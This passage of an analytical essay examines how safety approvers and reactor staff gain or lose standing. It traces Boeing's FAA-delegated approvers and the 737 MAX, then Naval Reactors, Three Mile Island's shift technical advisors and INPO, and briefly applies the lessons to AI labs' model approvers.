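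The new system probably also weakened the approvers' position inside the company. An FAA appointment was a personal credential, much like a licence, and could be valuable outside the company. Engineers who joined a company's unit gave up that status. An approver who fell out with Boeing would then lose both the job and the authority, and so would have less to bargain with. This is an inference from the rules, since no study has compared the careers of engineers under the two systems.

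A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the older approvers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and added, "That check is no longer there." This is one person's recollection, and the older system had the same conflict of interest, since manufacturers also paid many of its approvers. The threat of removal was also weaker than the engineer suggested, because the FAA rarely dismissed anyone and in one case took more than three years to act on its doubts about an appointee's work.

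The FAA had too few engineers to supervise Boeing's approvers closely. In 2019, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The office oversaw about 1,500 approvers, more than 60 for each engineer. An approver who wanted support against a Boeing manager could not count on knowing anyone at the agency well.

The conflict of interest was apparent before the MAX entered service. By 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, and it found that employees who should have represented the agency were representing the company. Boeing settled the cases for $12 million. It also agreed that the two people running its approval programme would not "advocate" for the company, which suggests that the problem went beyond a few junior engineers.

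### What the approvers knew about the 737 MAX

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. These included work on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

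The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described four occasions on which approvers knew something important and the FAA did not learn of it:

- In 2013 an approver accepted a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing email warned that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 an approver asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly and whether pilots could counteract it. Boeing reviewed the question, found no breach of a requirement and made minor adjustments.
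- Between 2015 and 2018 several approvers knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. The pilot had judged the result "catastrophic".
- In 2017 an approver knew that a warning light did not work on most of the MAX fleet, although the approved design required it.

Boeing disputes the first example. Its lawyer told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same document proposed using the name inside the company and a different description outside it.

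In 2016 the approver raised the problem only with colleagues, who explained it away. No rule required approvers to pass such concerns to the FAA, and these cases don't show that managers bullied approvers into silence. An approver's signature covers compliance with written requirements, so an approver who is worried about a design that meets them has no grounds to refuse approval. The approver has to persuade people instead, and that depends on standing. A more respected approver might have won the argument about repeated activation, but we can't tell from the committee's account.

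The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. However, it relies heavily on internal documents and acknowledges that Boeing fixed some safety problems on the MAX before delivery.

Approvers also depended on support from the FAA, whose own engineers often felt outmatched. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists over protecting the MAX's rudder cables and protecting the 787 from lightning. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents from the FAA's certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff in the FAA's aviation safety organisation replied, so the figure may not represent all staff. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons", which are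 foam toys. An approver who had heard of such cases would have had reason to doubt that the FAA would back a refusal.

### Boeing's survey of its approvers

Boeing surveyed its approvers about undue pressure in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part, about a third of the unit if it was as large then as in 2019.

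Roughly 200 respondents (39%) reported undue pressure, and four in five of them had faced it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In one place, however, the committee writes that these approvers had "perceived potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim than having experienced it.

The approvers' comments point to ordinary causes, including heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as approvers and as the company's technical experts. An engineer might advise a design team in the morning and judge its work in the afternoon. When the team's manager asks for a quick answer, the engineer may not know whether the manager wants advice or approval.

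Boeing's leaders interpreted the survey more favourably. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. John Hamilton, then chief engineer, said that managers received regular training on how to treat approvers and that the FAA had audited the company's response. Two former leaders of the MAX programme knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

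Someone can know how to file a complaint and still fear the result, so the 97% figure is consistent with the others. Most respondents did not report pressure, and the published figures don't show how often an approver gave in to it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, or they may have been too nervous to. Nobody ran a similar survey under the older system, so the 39% can't show that letting companies choose the approvers made matters worse.

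The FAA's enforcement work suggests the problem was real. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 about potential undue pressure on unit members. In *FAA Proposes $1.25 Million in Civil Penalties Against The Boeing Company*, the FAA separately alleged that managers outside the unit had pressured or interfered with approvers between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both crashes. It also alleged that staff in two of Boeing's approval units had for some time reported to managers outside the approved structure. These were allegations, but they came from inspectors and did not depend on who chose to answer a questionnaire.

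### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restored part of the FAA's control over appointments. Since January 2022, the agency has had to approve each new unit member at a company that designs aircraft. The law also made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with approvers' work.

The law also required the FAA to write rules making manufacturers run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. Each system must include a code of ethics stating that safety is the company's highest priority. Congress told the FAA to pay more attention to human factors, the study of how people such as pilots use and misunderstand equipment. It also ordered the expert review of companies that approve their own airliners, which in practice meant Boeing.

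The law left approvers on the company payroll. Boeing made its own changes to reduce the conflict. In 2021 it separated the administration of its approval unit from the design engineers and business divisions. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser to whom approvers could take concerns about their work.

### What the expert panel found

The expert panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys run by Boeing and two of its unions. It also held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour. The Boeing interviewees ranged from production workers to senior executives and a member of the board. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, covering safety culture, safety management and the approvers.

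The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with approvers or retaliate against them, and that the company was sending a clear message that approvers were independent. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and through furlough rankings, which affect whom the company sends home without pay when work runs short. The panel concluded that this affected how well approvers could do their job.

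An employer can punish someone without changing their formal authority. Some approvers reported that their managers' behaviour changed after they raised concerns. Others received different assignments that they had not requested. The panel listed limited career growth as a possible consequence of deciding against the company.

Boeing had also not put all of the reorganisation into practice. Several approvers in engineering had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An approver's ordinary company supervisor had authority over the approver's pay and career path, and also took part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA.

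Reporting a problem was also risky, because managers who decided on pay and promotion could be asked to investigate safety reports from their own staff. Employees doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, would keep them anonymous as promised. They preferred to tell their own managers, which doesn't work if the manager is part of the problem.

The FAA could also weaken an approver's authority. Agency staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the approver and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either.

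The panel came closest to measuring standing in its findings on recruitment. Boeing had introduced incentive pay to attract and keep approvers, but interviewees said experienced people were leaving and the company wasn't replacing them. Dulac and colleagues had suggested that, for NASA's technical authority, difficulty recruiting good people could be an early sign of falling prestige. The evidence from Boeing fits that suggestion but doesn't confirm it, because many senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic and the whole aviation industry was struggling to recruit.

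Boeing's human factors specialists also lost influence, without any formal decision to reduce it. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, they worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area, and the panel called their work on flight decks "the gold standard". Their influence then declined as Boeing reorganised, cut jobs, spread the specialists across the company and moved its headquarters away from Seattle. By the time of the review, the company was trying to rebuild the group.

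Boeing's executive pay suggests that the company gave safety little weight. In 2022, product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual incentive award. Executives also had to complete safety training to qualify for long-term awards, but the panel did not treat that as a measure of aircraft safety.

The review was thorough, but the report doesn't state how many approvers had suffered retaliation, and the panel described its methods as mainly qualitative. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more careful. The panel included FAA employees, one of whom managed the office that oversaw Boeing, but it still criticised the agency. Boeing gave the panel no figures to show whether its reforms were working.

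### Two engineers who held firm

A dispute that began in 2022 shows how retaliation might happen after an approver wins. The account comes from SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, so it gives one side. Two approvers insisted that Boeing redo its analysis of the computer networks on the 777 and 787, because new FAA guidance required different assumptions. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. After nearly six months of argument, the approvers won with the FAA's support, and Boeing repeated the work.

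Both engineers received identical negative evaluations at their next performance reviews, which Boeing uses to help decide raises, promotions and layoffs. According to the union, the engineers' manager admitted that he had rated them poorly at the request of the 777 and 787 managers who had been forced to redo the analysis. Boeing refused to change the ratings. One engineer left the company and the other filed a complaint through Speak Up.

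Boeing told the remaining engineer that the complaint met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the legal definition of retaliation, and closed the case. The union's account is the only source for this reply. Boeing had sent the FAA a report on the complaint, as the rules required, but would not show it to the union. In April 2024 SPEEA took the matter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes.

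If the union's account is accurate, the system upheld the safety decision but did not protect the people who made it. The approvers had enough authority to make a reluctant company redo expensive work, and the FAA backed them. But their manager's reported admission would be strong evidence that they suffered for it later. Boeing withheld the documents that could confirm or contradict this.

The case also shows why a legal ban on interference may not be enough. The engineers had made their decision before the reviews, so a manager could argue that a poor rating did not interfere with it. Retaliation is also hard to prove when a rating reflects several qualities, because a manager can describe the same engineer as rigorous or as difficult to work with.

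### The 2025 fines and the return of Boeing's powers

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA (2025) later proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of quality-system breaches at Boeing's factory near Seattle and a supplier's factory in Kansas.

The FAA alleged that after an approver determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, a Boeing employee outside the approval unit pressed the approver to sign for it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. In its announcement, the FAA didn't say whether the approver gave in. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed fines and continuing to strengthen its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025).

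If the allegation is true, the pressure occurred more than two years after Boeing had separated the approval unit from the design and business organisations. A single case can't show whether such pressure had become more or less common. The FAA proposed the largest fines the law allowed, but $3.1 million is small for a company of Boeing's size. The company would also pay the fines, not the employee accused of applying the pressure.

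Boeing kept its delegation despite the allegation. The FAA had renewed the delegation for three years from June 2025, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. But Boeing had lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of that power, and the company and the agency began issuing certificates in alternating weeks.

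For eight months, Boeing and the FAA each issued some of the certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which gave a rough test of whether Boeing's approvers were more lenient than government inspectors. The agency's findings on production quality were comparable whichever side issued the certificates (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026). On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue the certificates for all of these aircraft (FAA, 2026). Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026).

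The result is encouraging because Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors were checking aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups and that the company's powers depended on the outcome. Approvers may face more pressure once that comparison has ended. The test was also limited to finished aircraft, where an inspector can often compare a part with a drawing. It doesn't show how freely an approver can challenge the design itself, which was the problem with MCAS.

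The FAA has handed routine certificates back to Boeing but kept more of the work on new designs, where it examines difficult questions more closely itself. When it approved the 737 MAX 7, the smallest MAX, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other safety-critical areas. Requirements that Congress introduced after the crashes had significantly prolonged the process, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

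### Why a signature doesn't protect a career

An engineer who approves designs has power over one decision at a time, but the employer controls that engineer's pay, promotion and assignments for as long as the engineer works there. A manager who loses an argument over a design can still influence the engineer's performance rating months later.

An engineer can lose a lot of money over time even if the loss looks small in any one year. Suppose an engineer earning $135,000 receives a raise of 1% instead of 4% after refusing to sign. She loses about $4,000 in the first year. If her later raises are normal, she never catches up, and over ten years she loses more than $40,000. Even if managers punish only a few people, colleagues who hear about it may avoid the same fight or never apply to become approvers.

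The panel's recommendations would reduce the employer's influence. The panel suggested that Boeing and the FAA consider removing company supervisors from the annual audit of approvers, and that Boeing create an investigation process independent enough for staff to trust. Boeing could also let managers inside the approval unit set approvers' pay, although those managers would still depend on Boeing for their own careers. Having the FAA employ the approvers would remove the conflict, but the agency would need many more staff and might lose the detailed knowledge that comes from working inside the company.

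Separating approvers from designers too much would also cause problems. Some Boeing engineers told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with approvers, because a heated conversation might be seen as interference. Some approvers outside Washington State felt isolated, and in parts of the company approvers could not exchange information openly with designers while a design was still being developed. NASA's safety engineers also had little contact with designers before the Columbia accident.

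There is therefore little evidence from Boeing that the power to approve designs raises an engineer's standing by itself. That power can force a company to redo unsafe or doubtful work, especially when the regulator supports the approver. But Boeing had to offer extra pay to attract and keep approvers, and some still feared for their careers. An AI lab whose own staff approved models on a government's behalf would face the same conflict unless someone other than the managers of those models controlled the approvers' pay and promotion.

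## How did reactor safety become a respected career?

Boeing's approvers depend for their pay and promotion on managers who want the aircraft delivered. In the US Navy, by contrast, the reactor engineers who set the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, and programme managers control neither the requirements nor the money for meeting them. These engineers have long had a reputation as an elite. Commercial nuclear plants had nothing similar in their control rooms in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Afterwards the regulator created a post for engineers, which won little respect, and the industry created an inspectorate that chief executives took seriously.

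### How Rickover built Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the Navy's reactors from research and design to disposal. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, built it from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic agency, so an admiral who disliked one of his decisions could not easily overrule him.

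Rickover interviewed would-be nuclear officers himself, thousands of them over three decades, and turned away people with excellent records. His questions were often abrupt or hostile, because he wanted to see how candidates reasoned under pressure. Getting through the interview was something to be proud of, which gave the job standing even before new officers had started work. Nobody has tested whether the interviews picked better engineers than an ordinary exam would have. The officers also went through long and demanding training, so we can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of training.

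The director now serves for at least eight years, whereas most naval officers change posts every two or three. A director who accepts a doubtful weld to save a month will probably still be in charge if it cracks. An executive who cuts a safety unit and soon changes jobs rarely faces the consequences.

Private contractors do much of the design work, but Naval Reactors makes the technical decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that contractors based their recommendations on technical need instead of what headquarters wanted to hear. Other engineers reviewed the recommendations before contractors sent them as formal written reports, and slide presentations were not an accepted substitute. Naval Reactors also recorded the reason for every technical requirement, so if an engineer proposes dropping one 20 years later, colleagues can look up which problem it was meant to prevent.

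The board thought it crucial that Naval Reactors made safety the job of the engineers who owned the requirements, and not merely of a separate oversight office. An engineer who sets the requirements for a coolant pump also has to answer for what happens if the pump stops. Designers can't pass the problem to a less prestigious safety department, because there isn't one. NASA had put its system safety engineers in quality assurance, where designers could ignore them. At Naval Reactors, the people who raised safety problems also gave the technical approval that everyone needed.

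Naval Reactors' leaders also asked for bad news. When nobody offered a minority opinion, managers had to do the critical examination themselves. By contrast, members of NASA's Debris Assessment Team had feared ridicule for expressing such opinions. Naval Reactors taught its staff about NASA's mistakes. From 1996, it trained more than 5,000 people in a seminar on the Challenger accident, and senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session.

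### How much the Navy's record proves

By 2003 the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. This record is much more informative than a single plant's would be. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident every year, and the years were independent, the chance of such a record would be 0.999⁵⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.4%. At 1 in 10,000 it would be 58%, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be 95%. The record is strong evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 1,000, but it isn't enough to show whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or far lower.

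It also doesn't show which of Rickover's methods mattered. The Columbia board chose Naval Reactors as a model because it had succeeded, and did not look for organisations with similar rules that had failed. The Navy has no shareholders and no competitor that can sell the same service for less, and its reactors are smaller than commercial ones. The board studied how the programme was organised, but gave no figures on pay, promotion or applications that would show how much prestige its engineers had.

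The Navy learned to treat the rest of the submarine with similar care after the USS Thresher sank in 1963. Two months later it began SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help a submarine recover from it. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until it had passed a new certification. A programme manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and the one that verifies compliance. The Columbia board found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers, while NASA had waived requirements for about three-quarters of the shuttle's most critical items. The Navy lost another submarine in 1968, the USS Scorpion, which had not yet received full SUBSAFE certification.

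### A licence to run a reactor

Reactor operators have the most direct control over safety in commercial plants, and each needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, which includes handling faults on a simulator. Licensed operators may work the reactor's controls, and those with a senior operator's licence may also direct other operators.

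A company can't legally run a reactor without enough licensed people on each shift. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set minimum numbers in a rule approved in 1983. According to *Task I.A*, the agency's account of its staffing reforms, the rule mostly confirmed what it already required of individual plants. But a general rule makes it harder for a company to save money by leaving a control-room post empty.

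The licence gives operators more protection than most safety staff have, but less than a doctor's licence gives a doctor. It covers a particular plant and ends when the operator leaves the company, so an operator who quarrels with a manager can't take it to a competitor. But the company needs a long time to replace that operator, because the successor has to train for the same plant and pass the exam.

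Operators wanted an exam that was harder to pass by studying theory alone. *The Operator Feedback Workshop*, by McGuire, Walsh and Boegel, reports on three workshops held for the NRC in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta in 1981 and 1982. The 60 participants, mostly shift staff, wanted examiners with experience of running plants and questions tailored to the plant where the candidate would work. Some also thought the written exam was too much of an endurance test and spent too long on heat transfer, fluid dynamics and reactor theory. The complaint was reasonable, since operators need to know their own plant, but the crew at Three Mile Island had been confused by the behavior of heat and fluids.

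### What the crew at Three Mile Island didn't know

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the plant's second reactor. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped, and as the pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled. The operators used the water level in one tank to judge how much water the system held. The boiling pushed that level up, so they concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The water no longer covered the top of the reactor core, which overheated.

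Two weeks later, President Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, with 12 members under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission took more than 150 formal depositions. It found that mechanical faults had started the accident and that human errors had made it much worse. It named the actions of the operators and their supervisors as the major cause, but it also faulted their training, which had prepared them for normal operation and not for a serious and confusing accident.

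All the operators on duty had NRC licences and had learned to run reactors in the Navy, but neither qualification had been enough. Naval training may even have misled them, because it taught them to avoid filling that tank completely. As the tank appeared to fill, they saw more reason to reduce the flow of water that the reactor needed.

The President's Commission also recommended paying enough to attract highly qualified people as senior operators and supervisors. It wanted companies to give the people who would run a plant the knowledge engineers had gained while designing and building it. At the time, a designer who understood an unusual fault very well might be in another state when it occurred.

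### An adviser without command

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quickest response was to put an engineer, called a shift technical advisor, in or near the control room. Its *Followup Actions Resulting from the NRC Staff Reviews* (1979) gave the new post the tasks of assessing accidents as they happened and studying past operating experience. The agency called the post the best short-term way to do both, and allowed companies to propose alternatives.

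Lawrence Crocker, an NRC official, explained the reasoning to a conference of people who trained nuclear staff. According to his paper *Shift Technical Advisors* (1981), advisors needed a bachelor's degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and special training in accidents at their plant. They would watch the instruments, work out what was happening and recommend a response, but had no power of command or control.

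The NRC deliberately gave the role no power of command. An operator who is opening valves and answering alarms may have no time to ask whether the crew has misunderstood the whole situation. Someone with no controls to work could stand back and notice, for example, that pressure was falling while the tank appeared to be filling. At Three Mile Island, such a person might have suspected a leak much sooner.

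Companies had to put advisors on duty by 1 January 1980, only months after the NRC first proposed the post, and had another year to finish training them. Some companies chose graduate engineers and taught them about the plant, while others chose senior operators and gave them extra academic courses. An engineer recruited straight from university could meet the written requirements without ever having run a reactor.

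The job's future was uncertain from the start. In 1979 the NRC's staff decided that the requirement might end once companies had improved operator training and control rooms, but by 1981 they had not decided how much improvement would be enough. At newly licensed plants, the NRC required a separate safety engineering group, which could take over the study of past experience. One company planned to train new engineers as operators, use them as advisors for about two years and then move them elsewhere. This would spread knowledge of the plant through the company, but each advisor would leave soon after becoming useful to the crew.

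Experienced operators also had reason to see the new engineers as a threat. The NRC's commissioners were interested in requiring degrees for shift supervisors, and Crocker asked whether this would create two classes of operator and block promotion for those who had started without a degree. A 40-year-old operator with 15 years at the plant might have to listen to a 24-year-old graduate, and could need a degree like the graduate's to be promoted.

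### How crews regarded the advisors

McGuire and colleagues report that participants in the Chicago and Boston workshops, 47 people in total, saw the advisor as having little authority and too little responsibility to justify a separate job. Participants also complained that advisors often had too little experience of running a plant to help. At the Boston workshop, they said the control room did not have enough work for an engineer with a degree unless someone invented tasks.

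Participants liked the idea of having someone on shift with a broad view of the plant, but many thought a second senior operator, or more engineering training for existing senior operators, would provide that view better than an advisor. At some plants, advisors rotated with the same crew, while at others they worked a separate schedule, such as 24-hour shifts. An advisor on a different schedule has fewer chances to earn the crew's trust before an emergency.

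These workshops are unusually good evidence of the advisors' standing because they record what the people who were supposed to take the advice thought of the advisors. But only one participant was a shift technical advisor, so the advisors had little chance to respond to criticism. The operators also had an interest in arguing that experience mattered more than a degree. The participants came from 81% of the companies with operating plants in three NRC regions, but the companies did not choose them at random.

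An experiment from the same period does not rely on opinion. *Simulator experiments* (1984) describes a test of 16 two-person crews on a control-room simulator, half of them with an advisor, and reports that the advisor made no significant difference to overall team performance in four simulated emergencies. The test is weak because a comparison of eight crews with eight others could miss a moderate benefit. Designers had also anticipated these kinds of emergencies, whereas the advisor was most likely to help when a crew had misunderstood something unfamiliar.

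In a 2013 simulator study with Swedish operators, an advisor helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crews' performance overall. The shift supervisor gave the advisor tasks, and the advisor worked as another member of the team. Observers noticed that an advisor had a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room, without speaking to them. An advisor outside the room seems to see the problem more clearly but have less influence over the crew, because they have to persuade people who are busy inside it.

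### Why the NRC encouraged companies to merge the jobs

By 1984 the NRC was preparing to let one person be both advisor and senior operator. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advise the NRC, supported the option. The committee wrote in *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984) that better qualifications should attract better people, provided the qualifications brought "higher rewards and status". It wanted the change to be gradual so that plants would not lose experienced operators.

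David Ward, the acting chairman, wanted to go further and eventually require shift supervisors to have engineering degrees. He thought a separate engineer would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency, and that the person who understood the accident should also have the authority to act. A team of engineers at the site, always on call, could provide more detailed support.

Jesse Ebersole, another member, disagreed. He accepted that some of the "new, green" advisors might do more harm than good in a control room, and suspected that they had made a combined job look better. But he thought combining the jobs would remove the independent view. He pointed to the Air Florida crash of 1982, in which an airliner with two pilots hit a bridge in Washington, and argued that a third person in the cockpit would have prevented it.

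When the NRC's staff checked Ebersole's example, the official who had led the crash investigation told them that a third crew member would not have prevented the crash (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984). A presidential task force had also found no safety reason to add a third person to the crews of new airliners. The staff accepted Ebersole's main point that someone in the combined job would find it harder to take an independent view, but they thought that operating experience and greater acceptance by the plant's crew would make up for this.

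The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift (Generic Letter No. 86-04)* (1986) allowed companies to keep a separate advisor but encouraged them to combine the two jobs and eventually give the combined role to the shift supervisor. The commission wanted any separate advisors to rotate with a crew, read the plant logs and take part in handovers and training, so that they would know the plant's condition when an alarm sounded.

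Combining the jobs gave engineering knowledge to someone with authority. In an emergency, a crew may have to depart from the conditions of the plant's licence to protect the public, and NRC rules require at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure. An advisor without a senior operator's licence could only recommend it. But the combined role did not solve the problem Crocker had described, because a supervisor who has just ordered a valve closed may find it hard to see that the order was a mistake.

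Some plants that kept a separate advisor did not follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advice. The agency's *Issue 175* reports that in 1993 its staff counted 79 sites with a separate advisor and found that the advisor was only on call at 20 of them. The staff doubted that someone on call would know enough about the state of the plant. Some companies also gave advisors another emergency job, such as leading the fire brigade. An advisor fighting a fire could not advise the supervisor about the reactor, and a company that valued the advice would probably not have assigned the jobs that way.

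### An inspector that could embarrass a chief executive

The industry also began to inspect itself. After Three Mile Island, companies with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for operation and training and to monitor plants (EPRI Journal, 1982). INPO depends on these companies for money, much as Boeing's approvers depend on Boeing, but no single company controls it.

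Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, explains why the companies accepted this. An accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power and lead the regulator to impose costly rules on everyone, so even a well-run company had a financial reason to care how the worst plant was run. These companies could also cooperate more easily than most, because many had a local monopoly and did not compete for customers.

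INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The reviewers include engineers and managers from other companies, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than an outsider's because a shift supervisor from another plant, for example, has faced the same alarms and the same pressure to restart. The reviewers probably also gain standing at their own companies because they return with knowledge of other plants that their colleagues lack, although nobody appears to have measured this.

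INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 based on the team's findings. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows all of them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. Rees regarded this as a powerful form of pressure. Even a chief executive who knows little about reactor chemistry will notice when their plant comes last in front of their peers, and will then want to know what its safety engineers had been saying.

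Ratings also affect insurance. Nuclear companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer that they own. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a company money before any accident happens. This puts a small part of the benefit of safety work into the company's accounts, where it never appears in most companies.

Embarrassment did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders how badly they had managed the plant, and the chairman and president left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC, because a company that ignored its peers could expect tougher treatment from the regulator.

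### Did it work?

US reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and by 2000 they produced about 88%. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer, and no US commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. Although reliability is not the same as safety, fewer sudden shutdowns mean less strain on a plant's equipment and crew.

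It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, companies bought better simulators, and operators gained experience. Commercial incentives also changed. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared plants that companies sold to independent power producers with plants that stayed under price regulation. The plants that changed owners improved on measures of safety and also produced more electricity. INPO reviewed both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

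The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended in 2011 that the oil industry create a body like INPO. It noted that this would be harder for oil companies, which compete more directly, guard their technology more closely and use a wider range of equipment than nuclear plant operators. The recommendation shows that INPO was well regarded outside the nuclear industry, but the commission was looking for a model and did not test how well INPO had worked.

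### The hole at Davis-Besse

The most damaging evidence against the system came from Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole, more than six inches deep, in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which nobody had designed for the purpose, was holding back the cooling water.

The damage had developed over several years. In 1990, engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the lid so that workers could inspect and clean the lid properly, but managers repeatedly postponed the work. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid and rust in the air filters. After its own investigation, the company blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that regulations required.

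Operators at Davis-Besse had the same licences as those elsewhere, INPO's teams visited the plant, and the NRC had inspectors based on the site, but none of them stopped the corrosion. In late 2001, the NRC's staff prepared an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that it could be inspected for cracks, but then allowed it to run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to reduce the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision.

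The plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost the company about $600 million. A larger opening in the structure would have cost a tiny fraction of that. The case shows that a highly regarded system of checks can miss a problem for years if a plant's managers treat inspection as something to postpone. It doesn't show that INPO and licensing were useless, since we don't know how many similar problems they prevented.

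### Which measures raised the standing of safety work?

The operators at Three Mile Island already had licences, so licensing alone can't explain the improvement after 1979. Licensing did give operators a defined role in the plant that managers could not take away. The shift technical advisors had more education than the operators but no licence or authority over the crew, and crews who had never seen them run a reactor saw little reason to listen to them.

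Recruitment from the Navy doesn't fully explain the respect for reactor safety careers either. Naval veterans were common in the industry, and 47% of the participants at the NRC's workshops had served in the nuclear navy. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. These veterans brought strict training habits and a shared idea of good work. But in the industry they no longer had the long-serving director, control over requirements and protected budget that had supported them in the Navy.

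Peer pressure is a better explanation for the change in how executives behaved, because INPO was new and aimed directly at them. The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure worked best when executives also feared a shutdown. An idle reactor earns nothing, but the company still has to pay its staff and buy replacement electricity, so the threat of a shutdown gave safety staff an argument that a finance director would understand. We can't tell from the evidence how much each measure contributed, and they probably strengthened one another.

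Nobody seems to have tracked whether safety engineers at nuclear plants were promoted faster after 1979, or whether better graduates applied. We know a good deal about what powers these engineers had and how plants performed, but much less about whether ambitious engineers wanted the jobs.

### The objection about cost

Critics argue that the nuclear industry spent too much to make safety respected. A week has 168 hours, so filling a post around the clock takes at least four people, or five or six after allowing for holidays and training. If each costs a company $150,000 a year, the post costs $750,000 to $900,000 a year. The advisor's post may have been poor value at some plants, given what crews said about it.

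*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes 72% of the increase in US reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety requirements caused some of that work, but so did poor planning and low productivity on building sites. If nuclear plants become too expensive to build and a country burns more coal instead, the extra safety spending could cause more deaths than it prevents.

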